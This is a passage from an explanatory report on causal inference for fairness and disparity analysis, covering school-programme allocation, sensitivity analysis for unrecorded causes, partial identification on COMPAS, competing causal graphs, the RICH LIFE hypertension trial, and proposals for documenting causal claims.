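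The Justice Department says that the programme does not remedy a specific wrong. Walgrove and Newton (2026) disagree in *A Multi-Generational Fight for Desegregated Schools in Los Angeles*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, which was seeking to join the case in August 2026. They say the programme carries out a 1981 court order in a lawsuit that Black and Hispanic families brought over segregated schools. In 1968, 80 of the district's elementary schools were more than half Black, and almost all of those were over 90% Black, although Black students made up only 22% of the district.

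Whatever the court decides, the programme allocates teachers imprecisely. The Justice Department says that about 90% of the district's schools qualify. If the district divided a fixed budget equally among them, each would get only about 11% more than if the budget were divided among all schools. The rule also treats all students who are not white as one group, and it is based on who lives near a school, without any estimate of where smaller classes would help most.

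An agency can use much of the causal method without allocating by race. Bynum and colleagues' framework works for any division of people, including by neighbourhood or by the outcome itself, so a department could minimise the gap between poorer and richer students and then measure the effect on racial gaps. Suppose 70% of one racial group and 30% of another are poor, and a programme allocated without using race raises exam-taking among poor students by 10 points. The rate rises by 7 points in the first group and 3 in the second, so the racial gap narrows by 4 points.

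Fagan writes that universities may still recruit using factors such as socio-economic status, even when these correlate with race. But the Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", and opponents have challenged race-neutral criteria that officials chose to change a school's racial make-up. A department that targets poverty to reduce poverty therefore faces less legal risk than one that uses poverty as a substitute for race.

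*Reducing the Filtering Effect in Public School Admissions* (Faenza, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach to New York's specialised high schools, which admit students by a single test. Half of those admitted come from 5% of the city's middle schools. In 2016–17, the scores of students the city classifies as disadvantaged, mainly on economic grounds, looked like other students' scores multiplied by about 0.88. The researchers ask who should get a limited number of tutoring vouchers.

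Faenza and colleagues conclude that the vouchers should go mostly to average performers among the disadvantaged students rather than the best. Many students have scores near the average, so a few extra points can move a student past many others and into a much better school. But if the city announced such a rule, some strong students would have a reason to do badly on purpose to qualify. They therefore propose a lottery that gives average performers a higher chance without making it worthwhile to underperform.

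Their answer depends on the assumption that a voucher removes a student's whole disadvantage. If tutoring helped strong students much more than average ones, the best allocation could be different. The city could use the lottery to help check this by comparing the later scores of winners and losers who had the same chance of a voucher.

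## Checking the result against missing causes, rival graphs and trials

A causal graph alone can't show how much tutoring would help each kind of student in New York. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML...*, reports a 2023 talk by Zachary Lipton, who had earlier criticised parity metrics with Fazelpour. Lipton made a similar complaint about causal methods in general, arguing that they make problems in machine learning clearer but need assumptions that researchers can't really support in large observational datasets. In Hullman's account, a very hard social science problem remains after the calculation, because researchers still have to find out what affects what and people still have to agree on which influences are fair.

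But anyone who uses a parity metric or a prediction to choose an action makes causal assumptions too, usually without stating them. A bank that equalises approval rates to help a poorer group assumes that the extra loans will benefit the borrowers. A court that offers transport to the defendants with the highest risk scores, to prevent as many missed hearings as possible, assumes that transport would help those defendants most. Using a parity metric only to describe a gap requires no such assumptions. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, count this as an advantage of statistical measures, which can reveal a disparity before anyone can explain it.

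This reply gives a reason to prefer stated assumptions to hidden ones, because an analyst can change a stated assumption and see how much the result changes. It doesn't show that any particular graph is correct.

### How strong would a missing cause have to be?

In the hospital example, 40% of one group and 70% of another get a treatment that appears to lower each patient's risk of a hospital stay by 20 percentage points. According to the causal decomposition, equal access would therefore remove 6 points of the 10-point gap in hospital stays. Suppose the file doesn't record whether a patient has a relative at home who helps with their care. Patients with this help may be more likely both to get the treatment and to stay out of hospital.

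Park, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal decomposition analysis*, worked out how much an omission like this distorts the result. If the relationships are linear, the error in the estimated reduction is

α × δ × β

Here α is the difference between the groups in access to treatment, which is the target. The term δ is how much more common the missing cause is among treated patients than among untreated patients of the same group with the same recorded traits. The term β is how much the missing cause changes the outcome when everything else in the model is equal.

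The difference in access is 30 percentage points, so α is 0.3. Suppose having a helper is 40 points more common among treated patients, so δ is 0.4, and a helper lowers the risk of a hospital stay by 25 points. Then δ × β is 10 points, so helpers account for half of the treatment's apparent effect. The error is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. Equal access would therefore remove 3 points of the gap instead of 6, leaving 7 instead of 4. The two parts still add up to 10 because a missing cause does not change the measured gap.

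An unrecorded cause can also make the treatment's estimated effect too small. Suppose instead that doctors were more likely to treat frail patients and nobody recorded frailty. If frailty raised the risk by 25 points and was 40 points more common among treated patients, the treatment's real effect would be 30 points and equal access would remove 9 points of the gap.

An analyst can also calculate that δ × β would have to be 20 points to cancel the whole 6-point reduction. A helper would produce that value by lowering the risk by 40 points and being 50 points more common among treated patients. Someone who knows the clinics has to judge whether that is plausible, because the formula can't show it.

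Park and colleagues tried this on a survey of midlife health in the United States. Black women scored about one point lower on the survey's scale of cardiovascular health than White men of the same age with similar family histories of illness. They estimated that giving Black women the same education as White men would remove 37% of the gap. They also asked whether unrecorded experiences of discrimination could explain this result. If discrimination lowered the health score by about one point, people one step apart in education would have to differ by 21 percentage points in their chance of having faced it. Park and colleagues consider a difference that large unlikely.

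They also calculated a robustness value, which is how much of the unexplained variation in both education and health a missing cause would have to account for to change the result. A share of 10.7% would cancel the estimated reduction, and 6.4% would make it statistically insignificant. By a common rule of thumb, 10.7% is a medium-sized influence and 6.4% is a small one, so Park and colleagues conclude that a fairly weak missing cause could change their finding. Both scales are worth reporting because the estimate looks safe on one and fragile on the other.

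A large sample doesn't solve the problem. In the linear case, the robustness value r satisfies

r²/(1 − r) = t²/n

where t is the target's estimated effect divided by its standard error and n is roughly the number of people. With t equal to 5, which most researchers would consider overwhelming evidence, r is about 11% for 2,000 people but only 3.5% for 20,000. In the larger sample, a much smaller effect can produce the same t, and a much weaker missing cause could account for it.

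Recorded causes can help an analyst judge whether a missing cause could plausibly cancel an estimate. In *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Health Disparity Research*, Park, Qin and Lee (2020) considered a missing cause that affects health as strongly as age does. It would have to be 80 percentage points more common in one group than in the other to cancel their estimate, and the largest such difference among the recorded causes they compared was 20 points. They warn that a missing cause could still be stronger than any recorded one. Their older method also assumed that the missing cause was unrelated to race and sex, which rules out discrimination as that cause, but the 2023 formula does not need this assumption.

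### Reporting a range

Sometimes the data and the graph together don't determine a single answer. Partial identification means calculating every answer they allow and reporting the range.

In the child-protection example, officials helped 800 of the 1,000 families in group H, and 120 of the 200 unhelped families had another report of harm. If an analyst assumes nothing about the 800 helped families, anywhere from none to all of them could have had another report without help. The group's risk without help is then between 12% and 92%.

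Of the 800 helped families, 160 had another report. If help never causes a report, those 160 would also have had one without help, and the range narrows to between 28% and 92%. The analyst gets the single figure of 60% only by assuming that helped and unhelped families with the same file had the same underlying risk. Reporting all three results shows readers how much each assumption narrows the estimate.

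In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) developed a method for more complicated graphs. Their program generates thousands of models that agree with the graph and the data but differ in how the unrecorded causes work. It calculates the effect in each model and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The researchers tested it on simulated data for 50,000 people, for which they knew the true effects, and the ranges contained those effects.

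They then applied the method to the COMPAS data. Black defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than all other defendants to have a score above 5. Common causes of race and the score accounted for an estimated 23.5 to 27.7 points, which is the entire gap. The direct and indirect effects of race were exactly zero.

Those zeros arise because the graph has no directed path from race to the score, so under this graph COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. To get the graph, Rho and colleagues used a discovery algorithm, a program that infers arrows from patterns of independence in the data, and then applied some background knowledge. Someone who thinks police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct would draw an arrow from race to criminal record, and some of the 25 points could then become an indirect effect. The narrow range covers uncertainty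 about how hidden causes work within one graph, but not the possibility that the graph is wrong.

In the analysis of sex, the graph did allow an indirect effect through the criminal charge and record. The range was about 20 points wide and included zero. This result is less impressive than the one for race, but it is less likely to mislead readers.

Rho and colleagues argue that an influence through common causes can still be unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's score and nobody knows everything on the path. That may be right, but a county that wanted to reduce the gap would learn little about what to change, because the common causes could include neighbourhood, poverty or both, and each would call for a different programme.

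### When two graphs fit the same data

*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) shows how much one arrow can matter. Álvarez fitted two models to the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The models were identical except that one had an arrow from gender to credit risk. Two simulated loan officers used them to assess the same 300 applicants and approved anyone with at least a 70% predicted chance of being a good risk.

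| | With the arrow | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 44% |
| Men approved | 83% | 61% |
| Chance of ranking a good risk above a bad one | 56% | 56% |

The officers disagreed about 65 of the 300 applicants, although their models were equally accurate. Both models were poor, since guessing would score 50%. They also estimated opposite effects of gender. If every applicant were a woman instead of a man, the approval rate would be 45 percentage points lower according to the first model and 10 points higher according to the second.

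An organisation therefore can't use predictive accuracy to choose between such graphs. Álvarez treats the models as competing worldviews and doesn't ask which is correct. This approach suits a dispute over whether a lender may consider gender. But whether gender affects repayment other than through income, savings and the other recorded traits is a factual question, and these data provide little evidence about it. In the first model, the estimated weight on the disputed arrow is 0.383, with a margin of error that reaches almost to zero.

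Automated discovery doesn't remove the disagreement. Zanna and colleagues ran three standard discovery algorithms on the Adult census dataset:

- One found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths, through marital status and working hours among other variables.
- Another found the direct arrow from sex but no path at all from race to salary.
- The third, which allows for unrecorded common causes, could establish a fully directed path to salary only from marital status.

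An analyst who ran only the second algorithm might report that race doesn't affect pay. The data contain no record of inherited wealth or discrimination by employers, so the algorithm could not have included either in its graph. Zanna and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison of discovery algorithms in healthcare, by Nagesh and others, in which the choice of graph affected the later fairness analysis.

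Language models can also suggest graphs, and Zanna and Sano (2026) use one to guide causal discovery. A language model can supply facts that a table of figures lacks, such as that people usually finish school before they start work. But it has learned from what people write, so the arrows it suggests may repeat popular beliefs about a disparity that the analysis should be testing. A useful check would be to ask it for graphs of problems where trials have already measured the effects, preferably trials that took place after its training.

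Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph can hide serious discrimination. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) simulated 10,000 credit applicants and built in a direct penalty for women. They measured the share of decisions that would change if an applicant's gender changed along forbidden paths only. This share was 43% with the correct graph but fell to 1.2%, well under their compliance limit of 5%, when they left out the arrow from gender to approval.

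Yet the lender in this simulation approved 45% of men and 16% of women. Comparing approval rates would have signalled a problem that the causal audit missed, so an organisation using causal methods should keep its parity metrics as a check. Adding an unnecessary arrow to the graph did comparatively little harm, changing the result from 43% to 44.5%, though Kareem and Çeliktaş report only one such test.

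An analyst can also work with a graph that is only partly known. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, first groups related variables, such as all of a job applicant's medical results, because arrows between a few groups are easier to establish than arrows between dozens of variables. Some arrows between groups still have no clear direction, so several graphs remain possible. The method lists the sets of variables that would be right to adjust for under those graphs, measures the unfairness of a prediction using each set, and trains the model to reduce the worst result.

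In simulations with 45 variables in 15 groups and linear effects, this method left an average unfairness of 0.020. Two methods that tried to learn arrows between individual variables left 0.040 and 0.052 and were no more accurate. The new method's results varied widely between datasets. On the German Credit data, its unfairness score was 0.065, compared with 0.082 and 0.151 for the other two. These real-data scores depend on graphs from earlier papers being correct. The method allows for uncertainty about the direction of arrows, but it assumes that there are no unrecorded confounders, so it doesn't protect against a missing cause.

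Chikahara's method is for making fair predictions, but the same approach can help an agency choose an intervention. Suppose clinicians disagree about whether a treatment works or merely goes to patients who would have recovered anyway. Equal access would narrow the gap by 6 points if the treatment works and by nothing if it doesn't. Home visits would narrow it by 4 points either way. A hospital that wants to guard against the worst case should pay for home visits. If it is 80% confident that the treatment works and wants the largest expected reduction, it should equalise access, which would narrow the gap by 4.8 points on average.

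### How a trial measures a change in a gap

A trial could settle the clinicians' disagreement, but measuring an effect on a disparity takes more care than measuring an effect on patients as a whole. The RICH LIFE trial compared two ways of reducing disparities in high blood pressure. Jackson, Hsu and colleagues (2024) used it to work out suitable methods for measuring effects on disparities in *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions*.

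The trial enrolled 1,820 patients (57% Black, 33% White and 10% Hispanic) at 30 primary care practices in Maryland and Pennsylvania. The researchers randomised practices, not patients, to one of two groups. All the practices got better blood pressure monitors, staff training and regular feedback on their results. Practices in one group also had a care manager, usually a nurse or social worker, who could bring in a community health worker or a specialist if a patient needed one.

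To find the effect on the disparity, the analyst calculates the gap between Black and White patients under each kind of care and subtracts one gap from the other. The adjusted rates of uncontrolled blood pressure after two years were:

| | Without a care manager | With a care manager |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 46% | 43% |
| White patients | 29% | 26% |
| Gap | 17 points | 17 points |

Before rounding, the gap was about 1 point wider with a care manager. The 95% interval runs from 10 points narrower to 14 points wider, so the data are compatible with either a large reduction in the gap or a large increase. The same caution applies to the Dane County trial, which found no significant change in racial gaps. RICH LIFE also can't show whether the monitors and training narrowed the gap, since every practice had them.

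Wide intervals are hard to avoid in this kind of trial because comparing two gaps means combining four averages, each with its own sampling error. With equal numbers in every group, the standard error of the difference between the gaps is twice that of the treatment's overall effect, so a trial needs four times as many people to detect a change of the same size. Randomising whole practices usually widens the interval further.

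The result can also depend on how the analyst measures the gap. Suppose a programme reduces a harmful outcome from 40% to 30% in one group and from 20% to 12% in another. The difference falls from 20 points to 18, but the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5. If the analyst counts people who avoid the harm instead, the ratio moves closer to 1, from 0.75 to 0.80. Jackson and colleagues recommend a method that can report both differences and ratios, because common regression software tends to determine which one a researcher reports.

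Adjustment needs care even in a randomised trial. With only 30 practices, chance can leave one arm with poorer patients. *Challenges with hypertension self-care among survivors of adverse childhood experiences*, a qualitative study within the project, describes practices that ranged from clinics for low-income and underinsured patients to mainly suburban private ones. Jackson and colleagues use socio-economic status to correct imbalances between the arms. They adjust the disparity itself only for age and gender, so it still includes differences linked to socio-economic status.

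Suppose half of one group and a fifth of another often miss their pills, and a programme lowers the risk of uncontrolled blood pressure by 20 percentage points for those people. The rate falls by 10 points in the first group and 4 in the second, so the gap narrows by 6 points. But a regression that held this habit fixed would show no effect on the disparity, because the programme helps both groups equally among people who are equally likely to miss their pills.

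Doctors' decisions are harder to study because a programme can change what patients need. In one of Jackson and colleagues' hypothetical cases, uncontrolled blood pressure is 40 percentage points more common among Black patients under ordinary care and equally common in both groups under the new programme. Under ordinary care, doctors also strengthen medication for Black patients more often, by 8 percentage points, and the programme removes this difference too. Doctors treat patients with the same blood pressure alike throughout, so the difference disappears only because patients' needs have changed, but it could be mistaken for a change in how doctors treat Black patients. Simply adding blood pressure to a regression could introduce bias because the programme affects it, so Jackson and colleagues define a separate effect on decisions that accounts for need.

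A trial can also test a graph if the analyst writes down the prediction beforehand. In the hospital example, raising the first group's treatment rate from 40% to 70% should lower its rate of hospital stays by 6 percentage points if the graph is right, and by 3 if helpers at home account for half of the apparent effect. A trial would need nearly 7,000 patients in each arm to estimate the reduction to within 1.5 points. A smaller trial might show that the treatment works without showing whether the analyst had missed a cause.

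### What to write down before acting

Two proposals from 2026 would make organisations document their causal claims. Zanna and colleagues suggest a "Causal Card", a short form that stays with a finding as it passes from analysts to managers and auditors. It has six fields, which an analyst in the hospital example might fill in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting and claim | Raising the first group's treatment rate to 70% would narrow the gap in hospital stays by 6 points |
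| Graph | Drawn by clinicians; illness affects both treatment and hospital stays |
| Assumptions and omissions | Nobody recorded help at home |
| Stability | The reduction is 3 points if help at home explains half of the apparent effect |
| Status of the claim | Depends on an untested assumption |
| Response | Expand treatment first at clinics chosen by lottery |

Zanna and colleagues attach the status to a particular claim, because the same graph may support one claim well and another badly. They also allow "unresolved" as a result, which removes some of the pressure to declare a system fair or unfair. But the card's value depends on which rival graphs the organisation considers plausible enough to include, and it could leave out one that would reflect badly on it. Zanna and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing these graphs and haven't tested whether the card changes decisions.

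Kareem and Çeliktaş want stricter commitments. A lender would publish its graph before using an algorithm and mark each path from a protected attribute as allowed or forbidden. It would then digitally sign the record of every decision, with the signature linking the record to that version of the graph, so that an auditor could detect later changes. In a test, two experts drew the arrows separately and agreed fairly well on which existed and somewhat less well on which to allow.

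Publishing the graph first prevents a lender from choosing a favorable one after someone complains. The signature shows that the lender used the published graph and didn't alter its records, but the graph may still be wrong. The simulated lender that left out the arrow from gender to approval could have produced perfect signed records. Regulators would need to invite outsiders to challenge the graph, especially its missing arrows and the paths marked as allowed.

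Both proposals are mainly about whether a decision is fair. An agency that plans to act on a disparity should also state how it expects each group's outcome to change, what result would count as failure, and when it will check. This would take little effort and would expose a mistaken graph even if nobody had challenged it.

### Signs of an unreliable analysis

- The report gives an effect but no graph, or lists control variables without saying why each is there.
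- Nobody has calculated how strong a missing cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion.
- An algorithm drew the graph, and nobody who knows the setting has checked its arrows or asked what the data leave out.
- One disputed arrow decides the result, and the report shows only one version.
- The analyst treats a statistically insignificant change in a gap as proof that nothing changed.
- The report says that a gap narrowed but doesn't say whether the worse-off group gained or the better-off group lost.
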